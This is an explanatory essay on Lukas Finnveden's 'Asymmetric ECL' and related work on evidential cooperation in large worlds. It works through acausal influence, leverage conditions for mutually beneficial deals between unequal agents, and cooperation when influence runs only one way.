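# Lukas Finnveden's "Asymmetric ECL" and cooperation between agents with unequal influence on each other

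## How one agent's choice can be evidence about another's

Lukas Finnveden's 2023 blog post *Asymmetric ECL* is about cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or enforce a bargain, and who face very different decisions. ECL, or evidential cooperation in large worlds, means promoting the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that similar agents promote one's own. The simplest versions assume that everyone faces the same decision. Finnveden asks when such cooperation still works if the decisions differ, and derives a formula for when both sides gain.

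The post belongs to a series on Finnveden's personal blog. He cross-posted the opening post, *Implications of ECL*, to the Effective Altruism Forum as *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, with a note that the views are his own and not those of his employer at the time, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He describes the material as speculative and is not particularly confident in any single claim. One case covered in a companion post, *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, is that Alice thinks her choice is evidence about Bob's while Bob thinks his is no evidence about hers. Some of the research in this area came out of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with preventing suffering in the long-term future, and its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute. According to the Center's *Overview* of the literature, ECL is not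 currently one of its research priorities.

### A prisoner's dilemma between near-copies

Suppose Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms. Each can pay $1 to have the experimenter give the other $3. They play once, neither learns the other's choice before deciding, and each cares only about their own money. If both pay, each gains $2. If neither pays, nobody gains anything. If only Alice pays, she loses $1 and Bob gains $3. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each player is $1 better off refusing, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both pay than if both refuse.

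If Bob is an exact copy of Alice in an identical room, and both reason deterministically, the game can end only with both getting $2 or both getting nothing. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, points out that the copy need not be perfect. Bob might lack one of Alice's childhood memories, be better at basketball, or have read the rules in a different font. As long as the differences don't affect their reasoning, Alice's decision to pay is still very good evidence that Bob will pay.

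Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news, given everything one believes. The news that she is about to pay is good news for Alice, because it means she will lose a dollar but almost certainly receive three. So according to EDT, she should pay.

Causal decision theorists disagree because they count only what an act causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims at a good outcome, not at signs of one. Alice's payment doesn't affect Bob's choice, and refusing leaves her a dollar richer whatever he does, so on this view she should refuse.

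The case for ECL depends on this dispute, which philosophers have not settled. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, cited by Oesterheld, about 30% of professional philosophers gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% gave the evidential one. EDT is one of several theories on which Alice should pay. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) also lists functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory.

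Cooperation for this reason has an older name, superrationality, from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about it in 1983. He expected people to object that it sounds like telepathy. He replied, in a passage Oesterheld quotes, that schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13 rather than choosing the answer, so a child who gets 39 can be fairly sure of what the others got. Alice's deliberation is supposed to be similar, because she is working out what a certain way of reasoning leads to, and Bob is reasoning the same way.

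### Acausal influence

Real agents are not near-copies, so the argument needs a measure of how much one choice reveals about another. Alice's acausal influence on Bob, c_AB, is how much more probable she thinks Bob's cooperation is if she cooperates than if she does not:

c_AB = P_A(Bob cooperates | Alice cooperates) − P_A(Bob cooperates | Alice does not cooperate)

The subscript on P_A means that both probabilities are Alice's. Bob calculates his own figure, c_BA, from his own beliefs. The value of c_AB is 1 between exact copies and 0 between people whose decisions are unrelated.

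Finnveden starts from the game above with c_AB = c_BA = 0.5. If Alice pays, she loses $1 and raises her probability of receiving $3 by 50 percentage points, so her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Bob's expected gain is the same, so both have reason to pay.

The fifty cents is the difference between paying and refusing. It equals Alice's whole expected payoff only if she is sure that Bob refuses whenever she does. Some invented beliefs make the point:

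| Chance that Bob pays, if Alice pays | Chance that Bob pays, if she refuses | c_AB | Alice expects if she pays | Alice expects if she refuses | Gain from paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.5 | $1.25 | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.2 | −$0.40 | $0.00 | −$0.40 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | $1.70 | $2.70 | −$1.00 |

In the last row, Alice is nearly certain that Bob will be generous, but she still has no reason of this kind to pay, because her choice doesn't change what she expects of him. Paying is worthwhile in this game when c_AB is above one third. Oesterheld derives the general rule for two agents in the same position, which is that the benefit each can give must exceed the cost of giving it divided by the acausal influence. If each agent is 80% likely to match the other's choice, the influence is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit must be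 more than five thirds of the cost.

Oesterheld notes that the correlation exists only in the Bayesian sense, as a feature of someone's uncertainty. c_AB does not represent a force running from one room to the other. If two copies of a program that always cooperates play a thousand rounds, the record contains no correlation, because neither choice ever varies. The choices are correlated only for someone who does not yet know what the program will do and would learn about one copy from the other. Alice is in that position with respect to her own decision until she has made it.

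Since c_AB is a belief, information can destroy it. In a story of Oesterheld's, twenty people play a cooperation game by post, and a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction tells one of them that 18 of the other 19 are going to defect. Her own choice now tells her next to nothing further about the others, and her evidential reason to cooperate is gone. The worker tells every player something similar, so nearly everyone defects and they all do worse than if he had kept quiet. Oesterheld's summary is that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". (The players could escape by committing themselves to cooperate before they hear the prediction.)

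Bob's choice might also be linked to Alice's because he is good at predicting her and cooperates when he foresees that she will. Finnveden sets this possibility aside in the companion post with a no-prediction assumption, which says that agents observe nothing that depends on one another's choices. Only the similarity of their reasoning then links them.

### From two rooms to a large universe

Acausal influence rarely matters much among people on Earth. They already know a lot about one another, and few of them reason similarly enough for one person's choice to be strong evidence about another's. Oesterheld says that he would not treat his answer to a letter from Hofstadter as settling what the other recipients do. His 2017 paper, which introduced ECL under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality", applies the argument to a setting where the number of other agents can make up for how weak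 the evidence is about each one.

When there are many players, cooperating can be worthwhile even if one has little influence on each of them. In the postal worker's story, each of the twenty players can either add $2 to the payoff of every other player or take $5. Each gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. A player with acausal influence c on each of the other 19 expects 19 × $2 × c from cooperating, which is more than $5 once c is above about 0.13. This threshold falls as the number of players grows. Oesterheld supposes that the decisions of 99.99% of the agents in the universe do not correlate with one's own, and that the rest number "only" a billion, each 1% more likely to cooperate if one does. Cooperating is then evidence of ten million additional cooperators. That figure does not by itself show that cooperation is worthwhile, because some of those agents share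 one's values and give something up when they cooperate.

On this argument from physics, the universe is probably far larger than the part humans can observe, perhaps infinite, and so probably contains a great many reasoners, some of them much like humans. No signal will ever pass between most of them. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) had already imagined a universe with two matching halves, with a double of himself in the other half. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he need only throw a stone at the matching bird in his own. He called this "quasi-causing" and insisted that it was not true causation.

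Leslie and Leslie's double want the same things, but trade requires agents who make decisions in similar ways and value different things. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) questions how likely this combination is. In Oesterheld's example, one agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can gain one more unit for her own cause, or use the same effort to produce 100 units for agents with other values, perhaps by founding a happy society that makes art and does science. Another agent, who lives elsewhere, cares about art and whatever is interesting. Her world already has plenty of both, but it also has a lot of misery that she could relieve with little effort. If each agent does what the other wants, both causes benefit. Treutlein gives a general reason to expect such opportunities. The returns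 to pursuing a single goal in one place may diminish, so the first efforts toward a neglected goal achieve more than the last efforts toward a favoured one. Without contact or enforcement, the agents are in a prisoner's dilemma with a very large number of players, and the reasoning that led Alice to pay her dollar applies to them too.

No payment passes between distant agents, so an agent can gain from such a trade only if it cares about what happens in places it will never see. Someone who cares only about having pleasant experiences, or only about not doing wrong herself, gains nothing from what others do in another galaxy. Oesterheld therefore requires that a trading partner care about states of the world, including distant ones. Others must also be able to work out what it values and have the means to help. Finnveden says a person has "universe-wide values" if effects beyond the region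 of space she can physically reach would dominate her view of what to do, provided her choices had large enough effects there. Few people have only such values. He thinks it more realistic that part of a person's values fits this description, and he addresses his advice to that part.

### What counts as the same choice

In the dollar game, Alice and Bob can each pay or refuse, so it is clear which of Bob's acts corresponds to Alice's. The correspondence is less clear for the suffering-reducer and the art-lover. One founds a society and the other relieves misery, and these are the same choice only under some description such as "help the other side when that takes little sacrifice". *Asymmetric ECL* is about this difficulty. Finnveden calls another agent's act an "analogous action" if one's own act is evidence for it, even when the two agents have different options.

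People recognize analogous actions all the time without a theory. Oesterheld imagines a friend, Anna, who hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. If Bob then hurts his left arm, we expect him to bandage it with his right hand, not to bandage Anna, because we carry over Anna's reason for acting, which was to stop the bleeding. Comparing reasons also shows why a player can't exempt only himself from cooperating. A player called Dennis might hope to make it rational for everybody to cooperate except people called Dennis. But his reason for the exemption is that it suits him, so a player called Dana who reasons in the same way will exempt people called Dana.

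Reasons are less help in working out how much to expect in return. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players who make decisions in closely related ways own some cake and can send one another pieces, but cannot talk. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each. The second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. The third likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. Everyone is better off if the first ends up with one strawberry and two vanilla, the second with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. If a cake of the less-liked flavour is worth 1, and either flavour is worth 1 to the third player, the value of their holdings rises from 3, 3 and 1 to 5, 4 and 2. But infinitely many other divisions would also leave all three better off. If the first player sends the second a slice of strawberry, even identical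 reasoning does not settle how much vanilla she should expect back, because the players are not solving the same problem. Finnveden proposes looking for the analogy instead in the decision to follow a procedure that recommends an action to each party.

"Asymmetric" could refer to several kinds of inequality. One is inequality in numbers, since there may be a thousand agents with Alice's values for every one with Bob's. Finnveden finds that if everyone knows the numbers, they don't affect whether some deal benefits both sides.

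Alice's and Bob's beliefs about their influence on each other, c_AB and c_BA, can also differ, since the two may have different information. Bob may have learned so much about what Alice is going to do that his own choice barely changes what he expects of her, while she knows nothing about him. If c_AB is 0.5 and c_BA is 0, then in the dollar game Alice expects to gain fifty cents by paying and Bob expects to lose a dollar. *Asymmetric ECL* allows for such unequal beliefs, but its worked examples give both sides the same figure.

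"Asymmetric ECL" is mainly about differences in what each agent can do for the other and how much it must give up to do it. For example, Alice might be able to turn one of her dollars into five for Bob, while Bob can only give Alice money dollar for dollar, in any amount he likes. Even if both reason in the same way and estimate the same influence on each other, Bob still has to work out how many of his dollars correspond to her one.

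## When a deal between unequal agents pays both sides

Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5. Bob has no similar option, so her payment does not by itself determine a matching sum for him to send her. Finnveden addresses this by defining actions broadly enough to include thinking a certain thought and deciding what to do by a certain method. Bob can decide by the same method as Alice, and a method that takes account of each player's options will lead them to do different things.

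### Choosing a procedure instead of an act

Even a vague resolution can work this way. If Alice resolves to be more inclined to help the values of agents whose choices may be linked to hers, it is fairly clear what the same resolution would be for Bob. If both keep to it, both can gain. But the resolution leaves open how much each should give up, and Finnveden wants a procedure that would settle that too. Each agent looks for a joint policy, which recommends one action to every agent in a possible deal, and then carries out its own part. Alice would go about it like this:

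1. She considers the other agents who are trying to decide what to do.
2. She estimates how much more likely each of them is to follow this procedure if she follows it. She keeps only the joint policies that, on those estimates, do more for her values than pursuing them naively would, where "naively" means ignoring any acausal reason to help others.
3. She estimates how much influence each of the others believes it has on her and on the rest. She drops any policy that some agent, given its own beliefs, would expect to be worse than naive pursuit of its values.
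4. From what remains she picks a policy that everyone could easily settle on. It should be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for one agent without being worse for another, and it should divide the gains fairly. It should also either stand out as the natural choice or still work if the others arrive at somewhat different policies.

Alice and Bob share the procedure, and the policy gives them different tasks. So c_AB now measures how much more likely Alice thinks Bob is to follow the procedure if she does. Finnveden suspects that c_AB could be high even between agents in very different positions, because the argument for following the procedure doesn't refer to anyone's position. Under the procedure, Alice departs from her own interests only where she expects to benefit overall, and the same is true for anyone else who might use it. If nobody has any influence on anybody,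 the joint policy is for everyone to pursue their own values. Two agents can still respond differently to the same general argument, and how strongly unlike agents are correlated is a separate dispute.

Nobody could carry out the procedure in full, since step 3 alone requires Alice to guess what distant strangers believe about their influence on her. Finnveden asks agents only to approximate it, and he studies cases with two parties and a few options, hoping the lessons generalize.

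Lukas Gloor (2018) had proposed a much simpler approach in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog. One of his "cooperation heuristics" is to help other cooperators' values considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and to avoid hurting them for a comparatively small gain. He admits that this is very vague and captures only part of the possible gains. Ideally, everyone would maximise one weighted sum of all the cooperators' values, with the weights set so that each expects to gain equally, but he begs readers not to attempt this. Instead, he suggests starting with the value systems found on Earth and weighting them by how many influential people take the idea seriously. People would then find out what would help each value system and focus on what they are unusually well placed to do, compared with others on Earth.

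Gloor's answer to the problem of unequal agents is close to Finnveden's. Agents differ in their resources and expertise, in how common their values are and in how easily others can help them, so they will also act differently. But they can still select their heuristics in the same way. Gloor worries most about "superrationalizing", which is following a different rule from the one you think you are following. Suppose that most value systems favour the same few projects as yours. You may be content to think crudely about what would help other people, and expect them to be equally crude, which suits you. But people with unusual priorities have no such reason to be crude, so your choice is little evidence of theirs. This is Dennis's mistake, but harder to notice. Step 3 of Finnveden's procedure guards against it because it requires Alice to check the deal from every other side, although this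 takes far more information than following a rule of thumb.

### How much Bob should send

Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, Bob can transfer any sum t to Alice, and both must choose before seeing what the other does. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Alice expects to gain 0.5 × t − $1, so she needs t to be more than $2. Bob expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − t, so he needs t to be less than $2.50. If t is between $2 and $2.50, both expect to gain.

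Finnveden suggests that they would most naturally settle on $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about $0.17. A transfer of $3 would be a bad bet for Bob, because he would be paying $3 for an extra 50% chance of $5. It would leave each of them exactly $2 ahead if both complied, but the terms have to reflect the chance that the other side does nothing.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Suppose the policy has Alice give up l_A to provide Bob with g_B. Bob has a standard contribution, which costs him l_B and provides Alice with g_A, and he can scale it up or down by any positive factor k. Both gain if

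c_AB·k·g_A > l_A (for Alice)

c_BA·g_B > k·l_B (for Bob)

Alice's condition sets a minimum for k, which is l_A/(c_AB·g_A). Bob's sets a maximum, c_BA·g_B/l_B. A suitable k exists exactly when the minimum is below the maximum, which comes to

c_AB·c_BA·(g_A·g_B)/(l_A·l_B) > 1

Finnveden derives this result by multiplying the two conditions together, which cancels k. He interprets it in terms of leverage, which is what the other agent gains from an agent's help divided by what the helper loses. Alice's leverage is g_B/l_A and Bob's is g_A/l_B. A deal exists if the product of the two influences and the two leverages is greater than 1. In this game Alice's leverage is 5 and Bob's is 1, so the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. In the original game, where each could pay $1 to give the other $3, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 × 3 = 2.25.

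Only one of the two needs to be able to adjust their contribution. If neither can, a product above 1 doesn't guarantee a deal. For example, if Bob could send only $1 or nothing, he couldn't make an offer Alice would accept, even though the product would still be 1.25.

### When they disagree about their influence

Nothing in the two conditions requires the influences to be equal. Putting some invented unequal figures into the $1-for-$5 game gives the following:

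| c_AB | c_BA | Alice needs more than | Bob will send less than | Product | Transfer that equalises expected gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $2.00 | $2.50 | 1.25 | $2.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | $1.11 | $1.50 | 1.35 | $1.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | $3.33 | $4.50 | 1.35 | $4.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | $1.11 | $1.00 | 0.90 | none |
| 0.9 | 0 | $1.11 | $0.00 | 0 | none |

When Alice thinks she has a lot of influence on Bob and he thinks he has little on her, she accepts worse terms. A deal at $1.32 gives her about a dollar less from Bob than one at $2.33, but she still expects to gain about $0.18 because she is more confident that the money will come as a result of her choice. Finnveden adds in a note that the more influence an agent believes it has on others, the more willing it is to do little for its own values and have others do more for them. In an appendix to the companion post, he compares this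 to a market. Alice's belief that she influences Bob makes her care more about what he does, much as if she badly wanted his goods, and this gives him more bargaining power.

Some inequality is therefore compatible with a deal, and the 0.9 and 0.3 pair leaves slightly more room than 0.5 and 0.5. But because the influences multiply, a high one can make up for a low one only up to a point. If c_BA falls to 0.2, Bob will pay at most $1 and Alice wants at least $1.11. If it falls to 0, Bob sees no connection between what he sends and what he receives, so he sends nothing, and no deal between just the two of them is possible at any leverage.

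### Paperclips and staples

The dollar games have one agent on each side. For the large universe, Finnveden imagines that Alice wants as many paperclips as possible and Bob wants as many staples. Where Alice lives, a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Where Bob lives, each costs $6. So Alice can make six staples by giving up one paperclip, and Bob can make one paperclip by giving up one staple. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to follow it.

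If they are the only two, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, and there is no deal. Alice would want more than ten paperclips for each one she gave up, but Bob would be willing to make fewer than 0.6 in return.

Now suppose the universe contains huge numbers of paperclip makers in Alice's position and staple makers in Bob's. Alice still has an influence of 0.1 on each staple maker. She also has an influence of 0.2 on each of the other paperclip makers, and the staple makers have the same influence on one another.

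The extra staple makers multiply the help Alice can expect, but the extra paperclip makers also multiply the number of paperclips lost. If Alice follows the procedure, that is evidence that the other paperclip makers follow it too, and make staples when they could have made paperclips. Alice cares about paperclips wherever they are, so a paperclip that someone else doesn't make counts against the deal as much as one she doesn't make. With groups this large, her own paperclip is a negligible part of the loss.

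Write n_A and n_B for the numbers of paperclip and staple makers, and c_AA and c_BB for each group's influence on its own members. The conditions become

c_AB·n_B·g_A > c_AA·n_A·l_A (for Alice)

c_BA·n_A·g_B > c_BB·n_B·l_B (for Bob)

If one side can scale its contribution, the same steps as before show that a deal exists when

(c_AB·c_BA)/(c_AA·c_BB) × (g_A·g_B)/(l_A·l_B) > 1

In the example this is (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.2) × 6 = 1.5, so trade is possible. With groups of equal size, both sides gain if each staple maker makes between two and three paperclips for every paperclip a paperclip maker gives up.

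The deal has become possible because the loss is no longer certain. A lone Alice who follows the procedure is sure to lose her paperclip, so her own-group influence is 1. In a large group, she makes each of the others only 20 percentage points more likely to lose one. Finnveden notes that the formula also covers small groups if c_AA is Alice's average influence on all paperclip makers, including herself. With ten of them, the average is (9 × 0.2 + 1)/10 = 0.28. With these figures, trade becomes possible once there are 18 agents on each side.

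If each group consisted of exact copies, own-group influence would again be 1, and the result would be 0.06 however many copies there were. But if all four influences in the example were a thousand times weaker, the result would still be 1.5. A deal can therefore still work when agents have very little influence on strangers, but not when they have far more influence on those who share their values than on those who don't. Finnveden relies on the same comparison in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, and Treutlein has a parallel condition in which an agent weighs help from other types of agent against the losses when its own type compromises.

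### Group sizes, units and common knowledge

The numbers n_A and n_B appear in both conditions but not in the final formula. Suppose there are a thousand paperclip makers for every staple maker. If every paperclip maker gave up one paperclip, each staple maker would have to make between 2,000 and 3,000 paperclips in return. If that is too many, each paperclip maker could instead give up a thousandth of a paperclip, or one paperclip in every thousand it would have made, and each staple maker would have to make only two or three. The size of each agent's contribution can therefore offset the difference in numbers, provided contributions can be adjusted over a wide enough range.

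Group sizes matter when agents have a common goal as well as goals of their own. In *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), the research organisation Forethought imagines agents who each want simulations of themselves but also care a little about something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. If one agent moves a dollar from its private good to the shared one, that is evidence that every correlated agent does the same. Forethought divides the number of correlated agents who share the common goal by the number who share one's private goal, and notes that each agent should strictly be weighted by its degree of correlation. An agent that values the private good a thousand times as much needs this ratio to exceed a thousand for the move to be worthwhile. Each additional agent who shares the common goal but has a new private one raises the ratio, because its contribution to the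 shared good benefits all the others. Alice and Bob have no common goal, so extra staple makers bring more help for her but also more sacrifice for his side.

The units also cancel, because Alice's gain g_A is divided by her loss l_A, and Bob's gain by his loss. Counting paperclips in boxes of a hundred would shrink both of Alice's figures equally and leave the result unchanged. So one can establish that a deal exists without deciding how many staples are worth one paperclip in absolute terms. Choosing a fair deal is harder. The $2.33 transfer equalised the two gains in dollars, but paperclip makers and staple makers have no common currency in which to compare their gains. Treutlein treats this choice as a bargaining problem.

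The calculation also assumes that every paperclip maker is in exactly Alice's position and every staple maker in exactly Bob's, with the same beliefs about influence. This must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Otherwise they couldn't all work out the same deal and expect the others to follow it. Finnveden is optimistic that a fair amount of variation and uncertainty wouldn't ruin cooperation, though it would make fair deals harder to find.

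The assumption can fail if the two sides disagree about group sizes. Reasonable agents can disagree about this, because each may treat its own existence as evidence that agents like itself are common. The group sizes then no longer cancel, because Alice's condition uses her estimates and Bob's uses his. If each side in the example believes it is 25% more numerous than the other, the result falls from 1.5 to 0.96 and the deal fails. If each side instead believed the other was more numerous, they would find it easier to agree, but Finnveden expects disagreements to hinder deals more often than they help.

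### Where leverage comes from

The paperclip deal depends on a difference in relative prices, which economists call comparative advantage. One paperclip costs as much as six staples in Alice's world and one staple in Bob's, and the product of their leverages, 6, is the ratio between those two prices. If Bob faced the same prices as Alice, he would have to give up six staples to make one paperclip. His leverage would be one sixth, the product would be 1, and trade would be pointless unless the agents had more influence on each other's groups than on their own. If Bob's prices were the reverse of Alice's, the product would be 36, and the influence ratio (c_AB·c_BA)/(c_AA·c_BB) would need to be only about 0.03.

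Zach Stein-Perlman's *Universes can specialize* (2026) says that differences of this kind could be enormous between universes with different physics. He argues that if acausal cooperation works, each universe will mostly be filled with whatever it is comparatively good at producing, whether or not its inhabitants are the ones who want it. He thinks this specialisation matters more than goods that satisfy several value systems at once. He quotes an off-the-cuff comment from Emery Cooper, who expects such compromise goods to matter a lot too, but finds it plausible that universes with different laws of physics should specialise.

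Stein-Perlman has doubts about his own comparison with a market, because cooperators might do better to adopt a single combined set of values and all pursue it, in which case comparative advantage may not matter. Even if the comparison holds, high leverage doesn't entitle anyone to a large return. If Alice badly wants a particular QR code to exist somewhere in Bob's universe, many of Bob's neighbours could make it with as few resources as he can, so competition would reduce what he gets in return to just enough to cover the resources he uses. Stein-Perlman also expects advanced civilisations to simulate one another so that they can help only those who would help in return, a check on compliance that Finnveden's deals lack.

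## What to do when influence runs only one way

A deal between two agents fails if one of them thinks it has no influence on the other. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden looks at larger groups in which each agent influences another that doesn't influence it back. It isn't obvious that agents can reasonably believe influence runs only one way, because evidence normally works in both directions.

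*On the Symmetry of Evidential Support* (Molnar, 2026) collects seven proofs of the classical result that A makes B more likely exactly when B makes A more likely. For example, if a high mark in mathematics makes a high mark in physics more likely, then a high mark in physics also makes a high mark in mathematics more likely.

The two effects can differ in size. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that she has a 50% chance of cooperating, that he has a 10% chance, and that there is a 9% chance of both cooperating. Then

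c_AB = 0.09/0.5 − 0.01/0.5 = 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16

c_BA = 0.09/0.1 − 0.41/0.9 = 0.90 − 0.46 = 0.44

Bob rarely cooperates, so when he does, it is strong evidence that Alice does too. Her cooperation only raises his chance of cooperating from very low to fairly low. If their choices were unrelated, the chance of both cooperating would be 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The actual chance is 0.04 higher, and both influences depend on this difference. Dividing it by 0.5 × 0.5 gives Alice's influence on Bob, and dividing it by 0.1 × 0.9 gives Bob's influence on Alice. If the difference were zero, both influences would be zero, so one can't be zero without the other. The product of the two influences is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient, about 0.07 here, so a deal could benefit both sides only if the product of their leverages exceeded 14.

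This result applies to yes-or-no events. Molnar notes that the simple symmetry can fail when each side has three or more possibilities, because a single number no longer describes how the two sides are related. But whether Alice cooperates is a yes-or-no question, even if she has many ways of not cooperating. Strictly one-way influence therefore requires Alice and Bob to use different probabilities, either because they have learned different things or because they started from different priors (their beliefs before seeing any evidence).

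### A circle of observers

To show how different information could have this effect, Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle, with Bob on Alice's left and Carol on her right. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the neighbour on their right. Before deciding, each learns whether that neighbour paid. One player, picked at random, has to go first and so gets a made-up report that is equally likely to be yes or no. Everyone knows these rules.

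Alice already has good evidence about what Carol did, so her own choice hardly changes what she believes about Carol. She doesn't know what Bob chose, so her choice is still evidence about his. Her choice is also some evidence about Carol's, because there is a one-in-three chance that Alice's report is the made-up one. That chance would be smaller in a larger circle.

Alice can receive money only from Bob and send it only to Carol. If Alice pays her right-hand neighbour, Carol, that is evidence that Bob pays his right-hand neighbour, Alice. With an influence of 0.5 on Bob, she would expect to gain 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 by paying Carol, even though she has no influence on Carol.

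If Carol refused and Alice pays anyway, Bob sees a neighbour who paid, while Alice saw one who didn't. This difference could weaken the link between their choices. Finnveden thinks the players should probably pay regardless of what they see, because the argument for paying is the same in both cases.

This example breaks the no-prediction assumption, as Finnveden acknowledges. Bob sees Alice's choice before making his own, so he could respond to it directly, and her influence on him needn't come only from similar reasoning. One-way influence could also arise without breaking the assumption. Bob might have learned that he and Alice use unrelated methods of deciding, but nothing about what she will choose, while Alice still thinks their methods may be the same. Or they might rely on different intuitions about a strange subject. Finnveden can easily imagine such disagreements if correlations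 are only a matter of each agent's credences, but that view is disputed.

### Help those who think they can influence you

In Finnveden's main example, each of the three has two buttons. Each button costs $1 to press and sends $3 to one of the other players, and a player may press both. Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has 0.5 on Carol, and Carol has 0.5 on Alice. In the opposite direction all the influences are zero. (The post's printed list of values gives Alice's influence on Carol as both 0.5 and 0. The 0.5 should be Bob's influence on Carol.)

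If Alice pays Bob because he is the one she can influence, Bob's analogous action would be to pay Carol, the person he can influence.

| What Alice does | What this makes Bob more likely to do | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pays Bob, whom she can influence | Pay Carol, whom he can influence | −$1.00 |
| Pays Carol, who can influence her | Pay Alice, who can influence him | 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 |
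| Pays both | Pay both | 0.5 × $3 − $2 = −$0.50 |

So Alice should pay Carol. By the same reasoning, Carol should pay Bob, and Bob should pay Alice. The money moves around the circle in the opposite direction to the influence. If all three pay, each ends up $2 ahead.

Finnveden's rule is to benefit those who think they can influence you, rather than those you think you can influence. He borrows an image from a comment by Joe Carlsmith, that you should do the dance you want the people you can influence to do. Alice wants Bob to help the people who can influence him, because she is one of them, so she should help the people who can influence her. A similar rule is that Alice should especially help people who think she is powerful, rather than people she thinks are powerful, since those who think she is powerful care most about what she does.

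The calculation depends on matching the players' actions by role instead of by name. If Alice's payment to Carol were evidence that Bob would also pay Carol, Alice would gain nothing from it. Matching by role is plausible because the players differ only in their places in the circle and would each pay for the same reason. Players who also differed in their options would need something like the procedure in *Asymmetric ECL* to work out which actions correspond.

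### Why the circle has to close

With only two players, the rule and a quick calculation give different answers. In the $1-for-$3 game with c_AB at 0.5 and c_BA at 0, Alice seemed to gain fifty cents by paying Bob. But suppose she knows both figures.

Alice's reason for paying would be that it makes Bob more likely to pay. Bob has no such reason, so if he reasons as she does, he will keep his money. Alice might still be right that following a certain way of reasoning makes Bob 50 percentage points more likely to follow it, but in his position that reasoning leads to a refusal. Once she takes this into account, her influence on whether he pays disappears, so according to EDT both should refuse.

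This argument changes Alice's belief, and it works only if the link between her and Bob comes from similar reasoning. If she still assigned a 0.5 influence on Bob's actual payment for no reason, she should pay according to EDT. Finnveden excludes such cases, saying his results probably wouldn't hold for arbitrary priors containing unjustified correlations. Alice might also have some reason to pay if she didn't know what Bob believed, since he might think he could influence her.

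With three players in a circle, everyone who helps another player has someone they hope to influence. Finnveden thinks one-way influence gives people a reason to help only if the chain of influence eventually returns to its starting point or continues forever. He compares this to a pattern Oesterheld found when agents differ in whom they can benefit.

In one of Oesterheld's games, six people sit in a circle, and each can either give the next person $5 or take $2. Nobody can repay the person who helped them. But all six have reason to give if each player's choice is strong enough evidence about the previous player's. An influence above 0.4 is enough, because 0.4 × $5 = $2. The length of the circle makes no difference. If the players relied on ordinary rewards and punishments over repeated rounds, one player who failed to pass on a response could break the chain.

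Finnveden then arranges the players in a long line instead of a circle. The first player has nobody behind them to give them money, and the last player's generosity benefits no one. If the players don't know their positions, each can reason that someone behind them is probably thinking the same way, so they should give. If they do know their positions, the first player has nothing to gain from giving and takes the $2. The second player can work this out and also takes the $2, and so on down the line. An endless line with no first player would avoid this, and so would a commitment that everyone made before learning their positions.

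When influence runs only one way between two players, Bob influences nobody, so he won't help Alice, and that removes Alice's reason to help him. In a longer line of influence, the last agent would likewise have no reason to help, which would remove the reason of the agent before it, and so on back to the first. Ignorance can prevent this in a large universe, where agents don't know their position in the line. Oesterheld suggests, for example, that a civilisation might benefit from staying hidden. If every civilisation advertised its strength, the most powerful one would learn that it had nothing to fear from the others, and so it would not have this reason to be kind to them.

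Oesterheld allows players to leave out one group, agents who never cooperate for these reasons, because every agent who does cooperate can adopt that exclusion without being harmed by it. Narrower exclusions are risky, since a player who looks for excuses to leave others out has reason to expect them to do the same.

### Which evidence is worth paying for

Suppose the three players aren't sure who can influence whom, but can find out. Finnveden adds three buttons to the game, a, b and c, which cost $0.10 each to press. Button a reveals whether Alice has complete influence on Bob or none. She thinks these are equally likely, so her average influence is still 0.5. Button b does the same for Bob's influence on Carol, and button c for Carol's influence on Alice. The three results are independent. Each player begins by committing to a complete policy for which buttons to press and whom to pay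 after each result.

| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected receipts due to her choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Carol whatever happens | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Press a, and pay Carol only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Press c, and pay Carol only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |
| Press a and c, and pay Carol only if both answers are yes | $0.45 | $0.75 | $0.30 |

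Alice's only reason to pay is that she might influence Bob, so checking for that influence first saves her fifty cents on average. But if she influences Bob to adopt the analogous policy, he will check his influence on Carol and pay Alice only if he finds some. Alice then benefits only when she can influence Bob and Bob can influence Carol, which has a probability of one quarter.

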